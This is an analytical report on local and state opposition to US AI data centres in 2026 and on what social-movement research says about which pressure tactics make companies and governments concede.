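### Counting the projects

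Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* found that local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 American projects, worth $130 billion in total, between January and March 2026. As Gizmodo pointed out, Data Center Watch is run by 10a Labs, an AI research firm that also tests AI systems for weaknesses, rather than by activists. Data Center Watch said that the quarter roughly matched the whole of 2025, which slightly overstates the quarter, because The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026) gives the organisation's total for 2025 as $156 billion.

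The next quarter was quieter, with opponents blocking or delaying 45 projects worth $68 billion between April and June, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). One quarter's fall doesn't mean the movement is fading, because a few very large projects can change the total by tens of billions.

The bigger problem is that "blocked or delayed" combines cancelled projects with postponed ones. If a council postponed its vote on a $2 billion project from March to June and then approved it, the total would include the full $2 billion, just as it would if the company had given up. Data Center Watch publishes the totals for free but sells the project-level data, so the public can't see how many of the 75 projects were cancelled. Sightline Climate, an energy research firm, had only nine cancelled projects in its database in February 2026, Axios reported. The two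 firms may define their terms differently, but most of the $130 billion was probably delayed rather than cancelled.

Shortages of power and grid equipment also delay data centres. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reported Sightline's estimate that 30% to 50% of the 140 projects due in 2026 would be late, and attributed the delays to these shortages as well as to local resistance. A company still waiting for a transformer loses little when a council asks for another hearing, and may even prefer to blame residents for the delay.

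Some widely repeated figures have nothing to do with campaigners. One is the claim that half of 2026 US data-centre capacity has been cancelled. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), of the chip and data-centre research firm SemiAnalysis, dispute it in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* and trace it to a Bloomberg article about America's dependence on Chinese electrical parts.

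### Three hundred pauses, three delayed projects

A moratorium is a temporary halt on permits, usually to give officials time to write rules on noise, water or distance from houses. The newsletter Interconnected was tracking 55 local moratoria in April 2026 and 183 by August, and an October count passed 300. By the summer, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026).

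Campaigners deserve much of the credit for these decisions, as the large number of emails in Seattle suggests. Councils have few other reasons to turn away a big taxpayer, and the rules they adopt match what residents ask for.

Some places now restrict data centres before any company has proposed one there. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that Independence County, Arkansas, halted data centres until the end of 2031 because its water supply is limited, although nobody had proposed one. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year pause after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in Hermantown, across the state line in Minnesota. The pause applies only in Superior, so it could block future projects there but not Google's.

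SemiAnalysis checked what such votes achieve by going through the projects one at a time. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports the result. Companies had planned about 21 gigawatts of capacity in areas with a moratorium, and the moratoria were likely to delay about 2.3 gigawatts, in three projects. The rest escaped for one of three reasons:

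- The site lies outside the area that the moratorium covers.
- The company already has its permit.
- The pause will end before the company needs permission.

The audit is the best evidence on whether moratoria stop construction, but it covers only that tactic. Councils can block a project without a moratorium by refusing to rezone land, so the audit's findings are compatible with Data Center Watch's count of 75 projects. The audit also leaves out Texas, where Governor Greg Abbott has ordered a review of projects and a halt to new grid connections. Nobody can count the companies that considered a hostile county and never applied.

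Critics of the campaigns object that a company refused in one place will build in another, and the national figures are consistent with that. Sightline counted nearly six gigawatts of new capacity in 2025, while SemiAnalysis expects 38 gigawatts to open in 2027. The two firms may count differently, but the gap is too wide for that to explain much of it. Even if all 2.3 gigawatts of delayed capacity had been due in 2027, they would equal only about 6% of the capacity expected that year.

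A rising total doesn't prove that any particular project moved. Showing that would require following the project from its refusal to a new site. Whether a move counts as a failure for opponents also depends on what they objected to. Residents who objected to the noise of cooling fans have won if the fans are 50 miles away, but those worried about their electricity bills may have won nothing, because the new site could be on the same grid and served by the same power company.

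### New York's pause

State governments can close the gaps between local pauses, but few have tried. In early July 2026 lawmakers in 15 states were considering bans on data centres and none had taken effect. New York's legislature had passed a one-year moratorium on 4 June, according to French (2026), in *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*. Hochul did not sign it. On 14 July she issued an executive order of her own, which Hughes (2026), in *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*, compared with the bill:

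| | Hochul's order | The legislature's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | One year, for data centres over 50 megawatts without permits | One year, for new large data centres |
| Source of power | State regulators to finish rules on data centres supplying their own | At least one-third from renewable sources |
| Charges | Regulators to consider a fund that builders would pay into for the grid | New customer category for water and energy charges |
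| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Not yet signed |

The order exempts hospitals, research centres and educational institutions. It also exempts any project that already has its construction permits, one of the gaps that weakened the local pauses.

Public pressure very probably caused the order. Hochul's office said she had acted alone to answer residents' concerns more quickly. Politicians often claim to have listened to the public, but the timing supports her account, since the order came about six weeks after the legislature voted for the same one-year pause. She also faced an election in November against Bruce Blakeman, a Republican who thought a statewide moratorium "too broad" and preferred to let each community decide on each application.

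The campaign has continued partly because an executive order is easier to undo than a statute, and this one lasts a year at most. Supporters of the bill held a rally on 2 December, when the bill was still on its way to Hochul's desk, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026). Hochul's office had said in July that the order did not rule out signing the bill.

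### Who pays for the power lines

The neighbours' most complicated complaint is about electricity. A power company that connects a large data centre may have to build new lines and substations, and it normally recovers the cost from its customers. Lorraine McAvoy, a resident quoted by Fortune, said the cost of improvements goes "to the people, the consumers of the utility".

Suppose, with invented figures, that a power company spends $400 million on the upgrade and has 400,000 household customers. If the state commission spreads the cost over all of them, each household pays $1,000, or $50 a year for 20 years, before interest. The data centre's owner could instead promise to pay the $400 million in equal amounts over the same 20 years. If the data centre closes after five years, the owner will have paid $100 million, and the households will owe the other $300 million, or $750 each. The promise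 protects them only if a contract or a regulator's rule requires the owner to keep paying after the data centre closes.

The builders in Jay made a similar promise. According to Mills, they were committed to avoiding higher bills for other customers by using the mill's existing buildings, water and electrical equipment. Her announcement mentions no penalty if they fail, so judging by that document, the commitment is a statement, the weakest kind of result. It is still fairly believable, because reusing the equipment is also cheaper for the builders.

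New York is trying to turn such promises into rules. Hochul told the state's Department of Public Service to start a proceeding that would make data centres "either pay more for their energy or supply their own", according to *New York governor orders first statewide data center moratorium* (Brown, 2026). The state's development agency is also drafting a framework for community benefit deals, which would be binding agreements between a company and a local government. The local government could sue if the company broke the terms. Other states have considered or adopted their own rules on who pays for the grid.

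Secrecy is another obstacle. Companies sometimes ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, and residents cannot hold a company to terms they have never seen. Some states have begun to restrict these agreements, according to Data Center Watch.

### What the neighbours are not asking for

Most of these campaigns could win everything they ask for without changing what AI developers train or release, because a data centre that pays for its own power, uses little water and makes no noise can still train any model its owner chooses. The marches for a pause differ in this respect, though both want construction or training to stop for a while.

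In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that combines local objections to data centres with broader demands about AI. It would stop anyone from building or upgrading an AI data centre until Congress passes laws that meet a list of conditions. Some of these are local opponents' demands, such as no increase in household bills and a local right to approve or reject each project. Others are that the government must review and approve AI products before their release, and that the country must share in the wealth AI companies create. The bill's findings cite Demis Hassabis's conditional support for a pause.

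The bill would also ban exports of computer chips for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. This partly addresses the objection that construction would move abroad, but only for equipment that American export controls can cover.

Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine Democratic co-sponsors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Her statement, published by her office as *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), focused on surveillance by immigration agents and on sexual deepfakes, which zoning boards have no power to prevent. When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced the bill, the Associated Press wrote in PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) that it was unlikely to advance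 in either chamber. Unless Congress passes it by early January 2027, when the current session ends, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

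## What does research on other campaigns say about which pressure works?

Research on older movements suggests that targets tend to give in when refusing would hurt them a lot and agreeing would hurt them little. A company that needs a county's permission for a data centre can fit this pattern, because it loses money while the county board delays, and residents often ask for something it can afford, such as quieter fans. Most of this research concerns unions, civil rights groups and consumer boycotts, so it can help predict how AI campaigns will end but cannot settle the outcome of any of them.

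### Two costs

The political scientist Joseph Luders studied why some white people in the American South accepted civil rights demands while others fiercely resisted them. In *The Civil Rights Movement and the Logic of Social Change*, he argues that a movement wins when it can impose a high disruption cost on a target whose concession cost is modest. Disruption can reduce a target's sales, take up staff time and damage its reputation. Conceding means paying for the change and losing any customers or allies it drives away.

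The same campaign can therefore sway one target but not its neighbour. A shop with many Black customers would lose money if they stayed away, but a mill that sold its cloth in other states would lose little. Luders (2012), in *Local Struggles*, adds that targets consider what third parties will do. A shopkeeper might be willing to serve everyone but fear that white customers would leave. The historian Kevin Young similarly argues in *Black economic boycotts of the civil rights era still offer lessons* that the movement won the Civil Rights Act of 1964 because boycotts in Montgomery, Birmingham and elsewhere hurt white business owners.

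As an invented example, if a campaign costs a chatbot company $500,000 a week in lost subscriptions, guards and staff time, and the company expects it to last a year, the company would expect holding out to cost $26 million.

| Demand | Cost of holding out | Cost of giving in | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send parents safety alerts | $26 million | $8 million | Yes |
| Stop training new models | $26 million | $600 million | No |
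| Stop training if every rival stops too | $26 million | $20 million | Yes, if it trusts the rivals |

The company agrees to the alerts because they save it $18 million. It refuses to stop training because that would cost $600 million, 23 times as much as the protest. Campaigners could try to make the protest 23 times as costly, or they could change the demand. Most of the $600 million is revenue from customers who would leave for a rival with newer models. If every rival stopped too, those customers would have no newer models to switch to.

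How long the company expects the protest to last matters as much as what it costs each week. If the company thinks the protesters will go home after ten weeks, it expects holding out to cost only $5 million, and it refuses even the alerts.

Luders assumes that targets weigh costs, but some refuse demands out of conviction. Anthropic kept its limits on military use in 2026 although the Pentagon then ordered its products removed. Researchers who applied Luders's account to the civil rights movement in Northern Ireland concluded that the account also had to include emotional and ideological costs.

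The account is also easy to misuse, because whenever a company gives in, an observer can say that holding out must have cost more, and no outcome could prove this wrong. Comparing the costs explains a company's decision only if someone can estimate them without looking at the result, and companies rarely publish these figures.

### Fifty-three protest groups

In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), the sociologist William Gamson studied which groups win. According to Fuller's *What Works?* (2005), he chose 53 American groups at random from hundreds that existed between 1800 and 1945. He counted a group as successful if it gained most or all of the new advantages it sought, and 49% did.

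*Was It Worth the Effort?* (Giugni, 1998), a review of research on what movements achieve, reports that successful groups tended to make a single demand, give members benefits that others could not get, have a central bureaucracy and avoid splitting into factions. Groups won more often if they used disruption, including violence, and less often if they suffered violence.

Groups that wanted to replace their opponents mostly failed. Fuller gives the example of American labour organisations, which had some success when they asked employers for concessions and none when they wanted workers to take over the companies.

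Gamson mostly looked at how one characteristic at a time related to success, so he could not separate, for example, the effect of a central bureaucracy from the effect of a sympathetic government. *The outcomes of social movements* (Giugni 1994) reports the further criticisms that trade unions made up a large share of his sample and that one group's success may have depended on another's. The sample also ends in 1945, and most of the groups faced conditions unlike those of a campaign against a software company.

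Steedly and Foley reanalysed Gamson's published data in *The success of protest groups* (1979), considering many characteristics at once. They confirmed that groups threatening to replace or destroy established groups usually fail, and found that groups with many strong allies do better than those fighting alone. Violence did little to predict the outcome, because established groups reacted to it unpredictably.

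The strongest challenge to Gamson's findings came from Jack Goldstone, whose 1980 reanalysis found that organisation and tactics had no effect on success and that national crises mattered most. If he is right, a campaign's results depend largely on events it does not control. A third team reanalysed the data in 1992 and again found that factions and the aim of displacing opponents hurt a group's chances. The finding on displacement has therefore held up better than Gamson's findings on tactics.

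Studies of strikes disagree about violence too. Violent strikes succeeded more often than peaceful ones in France but less often in Italy between 1878 and 1903, and a history of American labour conflicts up to 1968 found little evidence that violence helped unions. Giugni suspects that the political setting explains much of the contradiction. A study of homeless people's organisations, which Fuller summarises, supports this view. Some organisations won by disrupting cities where they had allies on the council, while others won without disruption in cities that already had an agency for homelessness. Disruption can alienate officials who were already willing to help.

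As Giugni also reports, the political scientist Frances Fox Piven and the sociologist Richard Cloward argued that governments expand welfare to calm disorder and usually withdraw the gains once it subsides. A study that records only whether a group won would miss such a rollback.

### Why boycotts hurt when sales do not fall

Research on boycotts is closer to the AI cases because boycotts target companies. Brayden King, a management scholar at Northwestern University, studied 133 boycotts of 177 firms. The boycotts began between 1990 and 2005, and the national press covered them. According to Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011), about 25% won a concession. A target's share price fell by an average of 0.5% after the boycott was announced, and by 0.7% for each day of national coverage if the boycott continued.

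Lost sales do not seem to explain why boycotts succeed. King says in Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?* (2017) that a typical boycott has little effect on revenue. People who denounce a company often keep buying from it, and others were never its customers. The best predictor of a boycott's success was the amount of media attention it received, not the number of signatures or participating consumers.

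*The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) describes two ways to hurt a company. "Market disruption" interferes with its ability to raise and use money, while "mediated disruption" damages its image through the press or another third party. Large, formal organisations, public demonstrations and celebrity supporters brought more media coverage but had no effect on the initial fall in the share price. Sustained coverage then pushed the price down further. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) found that targeted companies were most likely to concede when coverage was heavy, especially if their reputation had recently declined.

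The 25% figure probably overstates how often boycotts in general win concessions, because King's sample left out boycotts that the national papers ignored. A company that has done something outrageous also gets more coverage and has more reason to change, so some of the apparent effect of the press may come from the misconduct itself. A fall in the share price cannot put pressure on a company without listed shares, such as OpenAI throughout 2026.

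Some boycotts reduce sales. Soule (2021), in *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?*, cites a 4.7% fall in sales after the 1990s campaigns against sweatshops and a $50 million loss for Fruit of the Loom during a 2009 boycott over a closed factory in Honduras.

Companies can also answer a boycott without conceding anything. McDonnell and King describe "prosocial claims", in which a firm protects its image by advertising its commitment to good causes, without addressing the complaint. For instance, a developer under attack for training on artists' work might announce a scholarship for art students. By 2017, King thought boycotts had become so frequent that companies might do better to "wait it out".

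### Do militants help moderates?

The firebombing of Sam Altman's home in April 2026 led reporters to question peaceful campaigners about violence. Experiments on other movements give mixed evidence on how much militants harm a movement. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports three experiments in which tactics such as blocking traffic and damaging property reduced support for the cause because people identified less with the movement.

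Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested how a radical group affects support for a peaceful group in the same movement. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Each participant read about two groups. The researchers randomly varied whether the first group had a moderate or radical goal and whether it used peaceful or radical tactics. In the climate experiment, the group with radical tactics damaged fossil-fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars. Every participant read the same description of the second group, which was peaceful.

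Participants who had read about stone-throwing supported the stone-throwers less and the peaceful group more:

| Average response to the peaceful group (climate experiment) | After reading about a peaceful first group | After reading about a violent first group |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Willingness to attend its events or sign its petitions | 48.9 | 53.1 |
| How radical its tactics seemed | 19.1 | 14.9 |

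A radical goal did not have this effect on support in either experiment. Simpson and colleagues think that violence by one group makes another seem more reasonable by contrast, so people identify more readily with the second group.

Random assignment makes these experiments better evidence of cause than any history of a real movement, but the gain in support was small, at about a seventh of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much people's answers vary) in both. Participants also read about the two groups in quick succession, which the researchers acknowledge may have encouraged them to contrast the two. Outside an experiment, opponents and journalists can present two groups as one. The experiments measured public opinion, and company managers may react differently.

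Whether non-violent disruption works may depend on how popular the cause already is. In Apollo Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023), 69% of the academics who replied thought disruptive tactics were effective for well-supported causes, but only 30% thought so for poorly supported ones. These figures are opinions, though they come from people who study protest professionally.

### Caged hens

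Farm-animal campaigners have long pressed companies directly. Lewis Bollard of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds many of them, counted about 3,000 new corporate policies in ten years. Between 2015 and 2018, campaigners persuaded almost all the largest American and European retailers, fast-food chains and caterers to promise to stop using eggs from caged hens. By the time of his count, almost 1,000 companies had kept that promise, 88% of those whose deadline had passed. Bollard has an interest in a high figure, but a rival group or a journalist could fairly easily expose a company that broke its promise.

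Animal welfare groups divide the work. Compassion in World Farming advises companies politely, while The Humane League uses petitions and protests against those that refuse to change. A company facing both can avoid bad publicity by working with the first group. Agreeing also costs little, because a restaurant chain pays perhaps 10% to 20% more for one ingredient.

Some advocates want to use the same method on AI developers. They recommend permanent, paid staff who press one company at a time, because volunteers alone may lose interest before the company gives in. They also recommend precise demands. Food companies readily say they are committed to animal welfare, but resist promising to meet a named standard because others can check whether they have met it.

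Campaigners can make a precise demand before the standard it relies on exists. Campaigners for slower-growing chickens got companies to promise to use whatever breeds a certifier approved once a study was finished. An AI developer could similarly promise to publish its results on whatever safety tests an independent body adopts. Advocates also suggest boycotting everything a company sells. Microsoft may have more to lose this way than a company that sells only a chatbot, because it also sells office software and games.

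The comparison is weakest on the cost of giving in, because an egg buyer can calculate the price of a pledge in advance, while a developer that holds back a model cannot know how much business it will lose. In early 2023, Google had over 90% of the search market but still treated Microsoft's addition of a chatbot to Bing, a rival search engine, as an emergency.

### Genetically modified crops

Europe's dispute over genetically modified (GM) crops resembles the AI dispute more closely, because campaigners were trying to hold back a profitable new technology. Public opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain between 1996 and 1999. Several European governments banned crops that the EU had approved, and from 1999 to 2002 the EU approved no new ones. In 2018 European farmers grew fewer than 0.1 million hectares of GM crops, compared with more than 70 million in the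 United States.

Events outside the campaigners' control helped them. Mad cow disease became a scandal in 1996, the first GM shipments arrived that spring, and scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep in February 1997. None of these events showed that GM food was dangerous, but newspapers began to write about it much more, and more critically. The campaigners also had Green politicians as allies in several governments. Each country could set its own rules, so a win in one put pressure on the others.

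Companies also made concessions. The British supermarket chain Iceland dropped GM ingredients in March 1998, and the other large European chains followed within about a year. In *Reputation, risk, and anti-corporate activism*, King (2016) calls changing corporate practice an incremental but key step for many movements. The supermarkets' decision showed politicians that shoppers did not want the crops. But national bans had begun in 1997, so the supermarkets reinforced an existing trend.

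The companies that gave in were the ones selling food. Monsanto, which developed the seeds, would have lost its main business by conceding, while a supermarket only had to buy ordinary soya. In AI terms, the campaigners won over the deployers, and the developers lost their customers as a result.

There are good reasons to doubt that direct pressure would stop AI developers. They accept heavy losses hoping for much larger profits later, and OpenAI lost about $540 million in 2022. AI is built into so many products that few people could avoid it entirely, and many users pay nothing, so they have no money to withdraw. These reasons apply much more to demands to stop development than to demands for a particular safeguard. The argument about losses has weakened since Anthropic sold shares to the public, because investors can now react to a campaign daily.

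### Algorithms that their owners dropped

Before ChatGPT, most campaigns against automated systems concerned software that scored or sorted people, such as tools for detecting benefit fraud. *Automating Public Services* (2022), a study by the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University, examined 61 systems that public bodies had paused or cancelled. Officials' own doubts about whether a system worked were a common reason, alongside lawsuits, press investigations and criticism from civil society groups. These reasons often occurred together, so the study cannot show that any one of them alone caused a cancellation.

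*The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), by Nari Johnson and colleagues, analysed 40 cases in which an organisation abandoned an algorithm because of actual or potential harm. The researchers identified six phases: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. Someone notices a problem, works out what the system is doing, publicises it and argues with the owner, who then decides whether to shut the system down. The phases can repeat, for example when the owner denies the problem and critics go back to gather better evidence. Access to information matters a good deal, because outsiders cannot diagnose a system they do not know exists.

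Both studies cover only cases in which the owner gave up the system, so they can't show how often the same pressure failed. That would require comparing these cases with systems that survived similar campaigns.

An owner can drop an algorithm quickly when it has a replacement. In August 2020, after the pandemic led to the cancellation of England's A-level exams, an algorithm lowered nearly 40% of the grades that teachers had proposed. Pupils protested, and the government abandoned the algorithm four days after publishing the results, because it already had the teachers' grades to use instead. A company whose main product is a model has no comparable replacement.

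### The predictions and the AI campaigns

Five predictions recur in this research. Each has at least one AI campaign that fits it and one that does not.

| Prediction | Fits | Does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Targets give in when holding out costs more than conceding | Hollywood's writers, who used a costly strike to win fairly cheap AI terms | The pause marches, which cost developers little before some of them halted training |
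| Limited demands do better than demands that threaten the target's business | Critics of OpenAI's Pentagon contract, who won a clause on purchased data | GPT-4o's users in 2026, who asked for one old model and lost it |
| Press coverage counts for more than numbers | Microsoft's protesters, who made most progress after The Guardian's report | Seattle's residents, whose 98,000 emails came before a unanimous vote |
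| Allies with formal power help | Critics of OpenAI's restructuring, who had two attorneys general to appeal to | Britain's musicians, whose allies in the Lords could not win disclosure |
| A shocking event opens the way | Bereaved parents, whose lawsuits led to new safeguards | The campaign for a weapons treaty, which the use of AI-assisted weapons in several wars has not rescued from the consensus rule |
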